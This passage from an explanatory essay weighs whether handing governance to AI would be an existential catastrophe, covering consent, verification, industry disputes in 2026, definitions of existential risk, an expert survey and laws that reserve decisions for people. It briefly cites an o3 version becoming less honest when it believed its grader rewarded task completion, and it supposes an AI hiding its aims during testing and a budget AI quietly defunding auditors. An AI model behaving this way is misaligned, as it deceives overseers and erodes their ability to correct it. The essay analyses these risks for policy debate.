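Mill and Krook are still concerned with results, though over a longer period. A benevolent AI might avoid this harm by leaving people enough decisions to practise on, as a good teacher does. But self-government may also have value apart from its results. Suppose an AI system passed the same laws that a country's parliament would have passed. The citizens would be just as rich and healthy, but many would feel they had lost something, because they would no longer be making their own laws. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund puts this point to experts as a question, "You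 might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but still has no right to operate if the patient refuses.

It is hard to say how much self-government is worth. Few people would give it up for a 1% rise in income, but most would give it up to prevent a famine that would kill a tenth of the population. Someone can therefore value self-government for its own sake and still accept handing control to AI if the benefits are large enough.

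Consent is another problem. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity would agree to such a regime, or what democracy would mean under it. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all. Anthropic once worked with a non-profit to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what principles its AI should follow, but Lovely objects that in such exercises the company decides what to do with the answers.

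A referendum on handing control to AI would answer part of this objection, but voters in 2030 can't consent for people born in 2060. Nobody consents to the constitution they are born under either, though they can usually amend it. The objection is therefore strongest against a handover that nobody can reverse.

Alexander's proposal also depends on people being able to tell that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts they could. If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions without a serious error, then even if those decisions are typical, people can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious errors is below about 0.3%, or one in 333. A national government makes far more than 333 decisions, so an AI making them could still make serious errors.

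The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way after the test as during it. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of o3 became much less honest when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing the task. No test can fully reproduce the most important situation, in which the system holds permanent power and nobody can punish it.

People would then be unable to correct a mistake. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that the great advantage of democracy is that people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. To illustrate how much this advantage could be worth, suppose, with invented numbers, that life under a good AI ruler is worth 100, life under human government 60, and life under a bad AI ruler 0. If people must make a permanent choice now, they should hand over control if they are more than 60% sure that the AI is good.

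But suppose people can find out whether the AI is good by waiting ten years, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1. They end up with 99 if the AI is good and 59 if it is bad, because in that case they keep human government. Waiting is better unless they are already more than 98.3% sure that the AI is good. If waiting lowers the value by 10, perhaps because people die of diseases that the AI could have cured, the threshold falls to 83.3%. And if the AI can behave perfectly for ten years while hiding its aims, people lose that value and learn nothing.

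Proof that an AI system was fully aligned, and would stay that way, would resolve the worries about verification and correction, but it would not replace the consent of the people the system ruled or let them make their own laws again. The fifth premise is still too strong, since a future outside human control could be good. AI Impacts' weaker version, that such a future has a high chance of being bad, is easier to defend because people would struggle to choose the right ruler and could not replace the wrong one. Whether benevolent AI rule would be an existential catastrophe is a separate question.

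### Expecting handover and wanting it

Many people who expect handover don't want it. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry had largely accepted this because people thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he urged the audience to reject the idea. Ball's essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), gives his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's.

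An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". The employee accepted it because they saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and because they feared human extinction more.

The two beliefs also need different evidence. Whether handover is good depends on what people value and how well they can align AI. Whether it is inevitable depends on competition and on whether companies and governments can agree to hold back. An expert AI engineer may have no special knowledge of what governments can agree on.

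The belief that handover is inevitable can also help bring it about, because people who see no alternative won't work on one. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If so, they may still believe that a government could stop everyone.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, opposes handing control to AI, but the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes another, in which people use AI to monitor and control AI, and well-aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or impose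 one.

The lack of a plan doesn't prove that handover is inevitable. In 1945 nobody had a workable plan to limit nuclear weapons, yet most countries later agreed not to acquire them. But those countries gave up much less than companies would by giving up superintelligence, because companies could sell its services to a billion customers and nuclear weapons offer no similar commercial return.

### The dispute of November 2026

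In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing control to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman also said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

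Neither of them named Anthropic, but on 25 November Mills reported for the news site Axios that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside that company. People familiar with its internal discussions said that some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources were anonymous, and "some employees" could mean a few people or many.

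Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. But Mills noted that Amodei also expected that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

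Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will to AI and that suggesting he did was "absurd". He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Castro reports that Amodei compared it to autocracy, which would be wrong even if an autocrat made decisions more efficiently.

Amodei takes a different view of AI systems that complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that giving them more independence is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He would still consider limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt. He accused unnamed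 rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

Altman, Wang and Amodei all say they oppose handover. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, but doubts that Anthropic or any other company has a workable plan to avoid handover. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Both critics could be partly right, since Amodei could sincerely oppose government by AI while his company builds systems that make it more likely.

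Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public. The estimate is one observer's impression, and public opinion may be less settled than Williams suggests. In *European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI system, while 60% of Americans opposed this. However, the survey asked only about a few seats, which is far less than control over society's whole direction, and people answered it before ChatGPT was released.

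### An AI system that allocates donor organs

Suppose a health service lets an AI system decide who gets each donated liver, and the number of patients who die waiting falls from 100 a year to 80. Most objections to handing over control are weak here, because officials can count the deaths, try the system in one region first, and go back to the old rules if the results get worse. Few patients would accept 20 more deaths a year so that a committee of doctors could keep making the decision.

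But the allocation also involves a question that medical skill can't resolve. Suppose one liver could go to either of two patients. Without it, the older patient has a 90% chance of dying this year and the younger one a 50% chance. If the patient who misses out survives the year, they will get another liver in time. A transplant that prevents death would give the older patient 10 more years and the younger one 40. Giving the liver to the older patient prevents more deaths on average (0.9 against 0.5), while giving it to the younger one saves more years of life (20 against 9).

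Britain has faced a version of this problem since 2018, when its health service began using a formula to help decide who is offered a liver. The formula estimates how much a transplant would extend each patient's life within the next five years. Critics object that the five-year limit counts against young patients, who could gain decades.

Under Amodei's distinction, organ allocation would probably count as a task. Treating it as one is reasonable if people first decide how to weigh preventing deaths against adding years of life, publish the rule and can change it. If the AI system also chooses the rule, it decides whose life matters more, which is a matter of government even in a hospital.

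### An AI system that sets a national budget

Suppose an AI system sets a country's taxes and spending, and economists expect incomes to grow faster than under parliament's budgets. Its success is much harder to measure than a fall in deaths. Money spent on pensions can't also pay for schools, defence or tax cuts, and voters disagree about how much of one to give up for another. Nobody can test both budgets on the same country over the same years, either.

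Consent also matters more, because people must pay taxes whether or not they want what the taxes fund. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from raising money without Parliament's agreement, and many later constitutions contain a similar rule. A taxpayer who distrusts the budget system would want a vote, not just the chance to ask for the rule behind it, as a patient can with the liver system.

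Mistakes would be harder to correct too, since the budget pays for the courts, auditors and elections that might overrule the AI system. If the system cut the audit office's funding by 5% a year, giving a plausible reason each time, the office would have about 60% of its original funding after ten years. The budget would also pay for the system's own computers.

Setting a budget is governing, in Amodei's terms. But drawing up a budget that halves child poverty without raising the national debt is a task, and an AI system could do it from start to finish. Parliament could then vote on the result. If its members had a week to read 2,000 pages written by the system, they would have little more authority than the loan committee that saw three applications out of a hundred. They would have more if they set the priorities first and could compare several budgets that met those priorities in different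 ways.

Central banks show how far a democracy can safely go in delegating economic policy. The British government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. Anyone can check whether the Bank has succeeded, and Parliament can take the power back. An AI system could manage the timing of government borrowing on similar terms. But setting such a target for a whole budget would first require deciding what the country should spend its money on, which is the decision Parliament would be giving away.

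## Whether this is an existential risk, and whether that is the right description

If a parliament gave an AI system control of its budget and could never take it back, the country would have lost something valuable. Calling that loss an existential catastrophe is a much stronger claim, and whether it is correct depends partly on how the term is defined.

### What the definitions require

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded this as a risk that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the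 philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction.

All three definitions cover more than extinction. People might survive the collapse of civilisation but never be able to rebuild it. Civilisation might also continue in a bad form that nobody can change, which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. A few people could impose such a world on everyone else, or most people could mistakenly want it. It could also be a world that nobody wants but nobody can escape by acting alone. This last case is closest to the argument about managers' decisions, and the boards in Critch's example were in that position.

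"Permanent" is a high standard. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered. A bad political order with a 1% chance of ending each year will probably end within 70 years. If the chance is 0.01% a year, the order has about an even chance of lasting 7,000 years, which is longer than recorded history. Even that would not be permanent if humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, though it would harm many generations. Nobody can measure such small chances in advance, so calling a political order permanent is always a prediction.

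"Potential" means what people could still achieve. Suppose progress stopped and everyone kept today's standard of living for ever. If people could otherwise have done far better, both Bostrom and Ord would call this an existential catastrophe, although nobody would be worse off than people are today.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), describes a stranger possibility in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. If people could otherwise have settled the galaxy, they would have lost nearly all their potential, but life on Earth might go on much as before. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably deny that this is a catastrophe.

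A risk can be existential even if the catastrophe it threatens never happens, just as a house can be a fire risk for a century without burning down.

### What people could lose, and how

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, and so can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- **Incapacitation** means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
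- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity no longer has any influence over the direction of civilisation.

Power over someone isn't always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it. People could also suffer one form of disempowerment without the others. In the galaxy example, they are largely disenfranchised but can still live well.

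Given these distinctions, the simple argument that people must lose power if AI systems gain it is mistaken. It holds for illegitimate power over others, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but not for the power to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, for example, and the patients gain longer lives. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about the power to get things done, so it needs a further step to show that people will lose theirs. The AI systems might take resources that people need, for instance, or use their new abilities to control people.

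Bales thinks AI systems are most likely to seek power over people when they are strong enough to take it but still weak enough to need human work or fear human resistance. Far stronger systems might have little reason to control anyone. Kulveit and colleagues would still be worried, because a society that had no use for its citizens might leave them without an income or a say even if it never gave them an order.

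It also matters how far an AI system's goals extend. Control over civilisation is of little use to a system that advises on a single share trade within the next minute, but almost everything could be useful to one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale. Bales regards the case for radical disempowerment as speculative because it depends on strong assumptions about goals and abilities.

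Bales wrote about AI systems that seize power and deliberately excluded a world that has become too complex for people to influence. But the three forms describe what happens to people, so they can also apply to the results of gradual delegation.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh focuses more on how a catastrophe comes about, and contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system escapes control and destroys or permanently cripples humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure software and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

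In the same way, an ordinary storm may bring down a rusting bridge, but only because nobody replaced the bolts. If inspectors replace six bolts a year while five rust through, the bridge can stand indefinitely. Whether AI's harms accumulate likewise depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Sometimes they act quickly, as American regulators did after the flash crash.

Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, the loss of control over managers' decisions would be gradual, but it wouldn't have to end in collapse. Companies and ministries could go on working smoothly for centuries without anyone being able to change what they do.

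### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases. "Benevolent" here means that the AI system sincerely and successfully promotes people's welfare.

| Case | Bostrom (2013): existential catastrophe? | Ord: existential catastrophe? | Form of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm loses control of its software and goes bankrupt | No | No | None on a large scale |
| AI systems run one country for twenty years, then people take it back | No | No | Domination and perhaps incapacitation in that country |
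| A benevolent AI system rules the world permanently | Disputed | Disputed | Disenfranchisement; domination is disputed |
| The production web expands until nobody can survive | Yes, unless the machines' future is desirable | Yes, unless the machines count as humanity's successors | Incapacitation and disenfranchisement |

One firm's bankruptcy is not an existential catastrophe. Its creditors sell the equipment, its customers go elsewhere and its staff look for other jobs. Kasirzadeh's account gives a reason to care about such failures in large numbers. If 10,000 firms used the same faulty software and failed in the same month, they could seriously weaken an economy, but it would probably recover.

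Twenty years of rule by AI in one country would be a national disaster if people had not agreed to it, but it would not be an existential one, because it would be temporary and other countries would go on shaping the world. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years after his death in 1975. A risk can still be serious without being existential. Someone who was 60 when the AI systems took over and died at 78 would never get their vote back.

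Nobody in the fifth year would know that the episode would end in the twentieth. If there were a 2% chance at that point that the system would spread across the world and last forever, the country would be facing an existential risk, even though historians would later record only a long dictatorship. This is one reason people can agree about what has happened so far and still disagree about whether to call it an existential risk.

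It is much harder to say whether permanent benevolent rule by AI counts as an existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer depends on whether the development that remains possible is desirable, and it might be if the AI system cured diseases and helped people to flourish. Ord understands humanity's potential as the futures that remain open to it. Permanent AI rule closes off every future in which people govern themselves, but that destroys most of humanity's potential only if those futures were worth much more than the others.

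Suppose the best future with self-government is worth 100. Someone who values the best future under a benevolent AI at 90 would probably regret the loss of self-government without calling it an existential catastrophe, while someone who values that future at only 20 probably would call it one. They disagree because they value self-government differently, even if they accept the same definition of existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, treat the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself.

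Philosophers also disagree about whether a benevolent ruler dominates people. Bales cites a view on which power over people isn't domination if it is used for their benefit. On another view, which Bales associates with Philip Pettit and Robert Sparrow, a ruler dominates people if it could control them illegitimately, even if it never does, just as a kind master still dominates a slave.

The production web story seems the clearest of the four because everybody dies at the end, but the "Earth-originating intelligent life" in Bostrom's definition could include the machines. If it does, intelligent life survives, and whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the machines' future is desirable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a technologically brilliant society with nobody there to benefit from it, "a Disneyland without children". That would count as a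 catastrophe, but a future of happy and thoughtful machines might not. Ord's definition mentions humanity, but he would extend that word to any new moral agents that people create.

Most people would call their own extinction a catastrophe no matter how happy the machines were. In ordinary debate, "human extinction" and "people permanently losing control of their governments" are therefore clearer terms than "existential risk".

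### Reasons for calling it existential

Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and try again, which is the best reason for acting on an existential risk before anyone can prove that it is real. Governments accepted similar reasoning about the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

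In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most such sprays as a precaution in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Companies could replace the gases fairly cheaply, but precaution is harder to apply to AI because delaying it could also lead to deaths.

People who favour the label also say that ordinary risk management waits for losses, which is often true. Insurers price car insurance from past accidents, and the American rule that pauses trading in a falling share came after the flash crash.

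But engineers do not wait for a dam to burst before they strengthen it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises a survey of AI experts, notes that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. The survey's full report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), cites American dam-safety guidelines as examples of such frameworks.

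Nobody owns the risk that a whole society will lose control of its decisions, whereas a dam has an owner, and engineers can calculate how much water it will hold. A bank's risk managers record threats to the bank, so they could report that a new lending system was safe even if it made the country slightly more dependent on software. The word "existential" directs attention to a loss that doesn't appear in any one organisation's accounts.

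### Reasons against

The probabilities are mostly guesses. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38%. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 10%, although that includes outcomes other than extinction. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from.

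Even a 0.38% chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to about 30 million deaths in today's population, which would justify a great deal of caution. But if the true chance were a thousand times smaller, the average would be about 30,000 deaths, and no one can show which figure is closer to the truth. The tournament's figures also concern extinction, so they don't measure the chance that people will survive but have no influence. It is therefore better to justify a safety measure by benefits that don't depend on one estimate. For example, keeping trained loan officers protects a bank against a software failure next month as well as a loss of control next century.

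Critics also fear that governments will use an existential threat to justify emergency powers. Egypt declared a state of emergency in 1981, after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat, and kept it in force until 2012. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what it would take to stop individuals from using a future technology to devastate civilisation. One possibility he considered was making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones. He meant this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that such surveillance could help a tyrant. If the surveillance became permanent, it could itself create the kind of dystopia Ord describes.

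The danger is real, but it comes from the powers governments choose, and a serious threat doesn't always lead to martial law. For example, nuclear power stations could cause terrible accidents, but democracies mostly regulate them with licences and inspectors.

Another complaint is that talk of existential risk hides ordinary questions about who is responsible. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers answered an open letter that had called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Robodebt supports their view, because officials had received legal advice and failed to act on it. A minister who described that scheme as a step in humanity's loss of control to machines would have had a convenient excuse for their failure.

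Accountability also has limits. In Critch's story, every board could follow the law and please its shareholders, and a court might find nobody to punish. Holding someone responsible works best when that person could have acted differently without being replaced by a competitor who would not have done so.

### Whether it distracts from present harm

The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" raises the concern that attention is limited, so people who fear extinction will care less about biased software or lost jobs.

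Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, highlighted its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then answered questions about their concerns.

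People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The sample was large, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that fear of one harm reduces fear of another.

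The experiments did not test whether the same is true of institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between topics. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure how journalists, research funders or governments divide their time and money, or how reading such headlines every week for years affects people.

Some evidence suggests that institutions have to choose between addressing a possible catastrophe and addressing present harms. When Britain held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, signed a letter calling it a missed opportunity. They objected that it concentrated on the most advanced AI systems and neglected people whom AI was already affecting at work. But the letter doesn't show that fear of catastrophe drew attention away from those people,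 since without that fear the government might not have held a summit on AI at all.

The headlines in the experiments were also about dramatic threats, not a slow loss of control through delegation to AI. That risk might compete less with present concerns because it grows out of them. For example, making it easier to appeal against a welfare decision helps today's claimants and also keeps people in charge of the system.

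### Other names for the same worry

"Systemic risk" comes from finance, where it describes a failure that spreads from one institution to many others. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of academic work, uses the term for large-scale harm to society, and includes loss of control alongside environmental harm, discrimination and failures of governance. The term suits the argument in one respect, because it draws attention to connections. A regulator who examined each bank separately might never notice that all of them depended on the same lending model. But systemic failures can be brief, so the term doesn't distinguish a short banking crisis from a century in which nobody can change how banks lend.

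"Loss of human agency" is a plainer description of what people would lose. Saeri and colleagues included it among 24 risks in a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

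Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
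| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Loss of human agency wasn't among the five most common choices either when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of human agency, more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with practical measures in place.

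"Catastrophic" had a much lower threshold in the survey than "existential" does. More than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion was enough. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening humanity's potential. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the survey, told experts to judge a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most severe one, so a risk could count as catastrophic for its financial cost alone.

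The survey is also a poor test of the argument about managers' decisions, because it splits the argument across several categories. "Loss of human agency" covered the delegation of key decisions to AI, people's feelings of powerlessness and the weakening of their minds. The survey treated competition, misaligned AI and the centralisation of power as separate risks. Saeri and colleagues mention the theory of gradual disempowerment in discussing why risks such as centralisation of power might persist, so some experts who worried about gradual disempowerment may have given their points to a category other than "loss of human agency".

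Five years is also a short time for a gradual process. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because people might neglect it until 2030, and by then the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes could have passed. An expert who agreed could still rate the harm by 2030 as modest without contradiction.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The experts specialise in AI risks, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about them. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen." The results are more useful for comparing priorities than for predicting disasters, although the average severities of the top five are too close for their exact order to mean much.

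A third name, "failure of delegation", makes the problem sound ordinary, which is often an advantage. Managers have always had to decide what to delegate, how to check the results and when to take a decision back. A board that sees the problem this way can ask who approved the purchasing software, how much it may spend and who could take over from it at short notice. The board can answer those questions now without taking a position on the distant future.

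However, "failure of delegation" suggests that someone delegated badly, and a society could lose control even if every manager delegated sensibly. The phrase accurately describes a retailer that can't explain its own prices, which it would be absurd to call an existential risk. But it would be far too mild for a world in which no electorate could ever again change its government's course.

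## Laws and agreements that reserve decisions for people

A parliament can pass laws to prevent a loss of control without first deciding whether to call the danger existential. Some laws already stop companies from leaving certain decisions to software, and others give people the means to overrule it. The argument's second premise, that people will give most decisions to AI systems, fails if the law keeps enough decisions with people. The fourth, that people will then lose control, fails if they can still correct what the systems do. Rules for the most capable AI models mainly address the third, that AI systems will take decisions nobody gave them.

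| Measure | What it requires | In force in December 2026? | Premise it would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can follow, overrule and stop high-risk AI systems | No, applies from December 2027 | 4 |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Limits on important decisions made solely by software | Yes | 2 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person decides whether to dismiss a platform worker | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 | 2 |
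| Company law in many places | Directors are people | Yes | 2 |
| US and Chinese nuclear statement | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement, not law | 2 |
| RAND's minimum participation | People hold enough votes in high-stakes decisions | No, a proposal | 2 and 4 |
| EU product liability | Makers pay for harm from defective software | New rules from 9 December 2026 | 2, indirectly |
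| Three bills in the US Congress | Tests of the most capable models, and powers to block them | No | 3 |
| Manchester Compact | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | No, a proposal | 3 and 4 |

### Duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, reverse their output and stop them safely. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. If software identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national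 law can waive this requirement for the police and border control.

Article 14 would cover the retail company's software for screening job applicants, but not its programs for setting prices and signing contracts with suppliers, because the Act doesn't list those as high-risk.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules, so many of them do not yet apply even to the listed systems. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

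Article 14 makes oversight possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone has time for it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum time per case. The people who tested Claude Code could stop every command but still let most of the dangerous ones through.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest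 the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve". The case concerned Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. Schufa argued that it only calculated the scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court considered who had real authority as well as who had formal authority, and ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

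### Dismissing workers and appointing directors

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a person may decide to end these workers' contracts or suspend their accounts. The platform must give its reasons in writing and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks.

The directive also forbids platforms to punish the people who oversee their software for overruling it, so reviewers have less reason to approve doubtful decisions out of fear of blame. But the directive doesn't protect a shop assistant or a warehouse worker whose employer uses the same kind of software. In December 2025 the European Parliament called for rules on algorithmic management that would cover workplaces generally.

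In 2025, California's legislature passed a wider rule, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers opened the new session in December 2026 with bills on worker and consumer-data protections, self-improving AI and independent oversight of AI developers.

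California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use software to replace human judgement in significant decisions, including decisions about employees. Businesses must comply from January 2027. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Someone who signs without reading the output would not meet that test, though an inspector would have to discover this.

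Company law also reserves some board seats for people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of its public companies, and Britain requires at least one human director. A Delaware company therefore couldn't give an AI system a board seat like the one SKAI has at Kazakhstan's wealth fund, but its directors could still follow an AI system's advice on every vote.

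Judges can limit how far directors rely on others. In 2011 an Australian judge found that directors of Centro, a shopping centre group, had breached their duties by approving accounts that wrongly classed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had trusted their managers and auditors, and pointed to the volume of papers they received. The judge replied that a board can control how much information it gets. The same reasoning would count against directors who read only an AI system's summary. But Centro's directors knew about the debts and could have spotted the mistake by reading the accounts carefully. If an AI system prepares the accounts as well as the summary, careful reading may not be enough to reveal a mistake.

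### Nuclear weapons and minimum human participation

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. A 2025 United Nations General Assembly resolution also called for human control, but it isn't binding, and several nuclear-armed states voted against it. The American and Chinese statement has no inspections or penalties. Its main strength is that neither president had an obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision.

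The statement covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors. If software had assessed the evidence instead of Petrov and reported to Soviet leaders that an attack was certain, people would still have controlled the decision, but they would have had only minutes to make it and only one account of the facts.

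RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux would extend the principle to other high-stakes decisions in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in any group with enough power to settle such a decision. The minimum would depend on how much the decision needs public legitimacy and how easily people could reverse it.

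On the five-seat loan committee, the rule's wording would determine how many seats AI systems could hold. They could hold two if every group able to settle an application had to include at least one person. They could hold only one if people had to make up most of every such group, because two AI systems and one person would form a majority of the committee. Neither version would help if an AI system had already cut a hundred applications to three, so the rule would also have to cover the shortlist.

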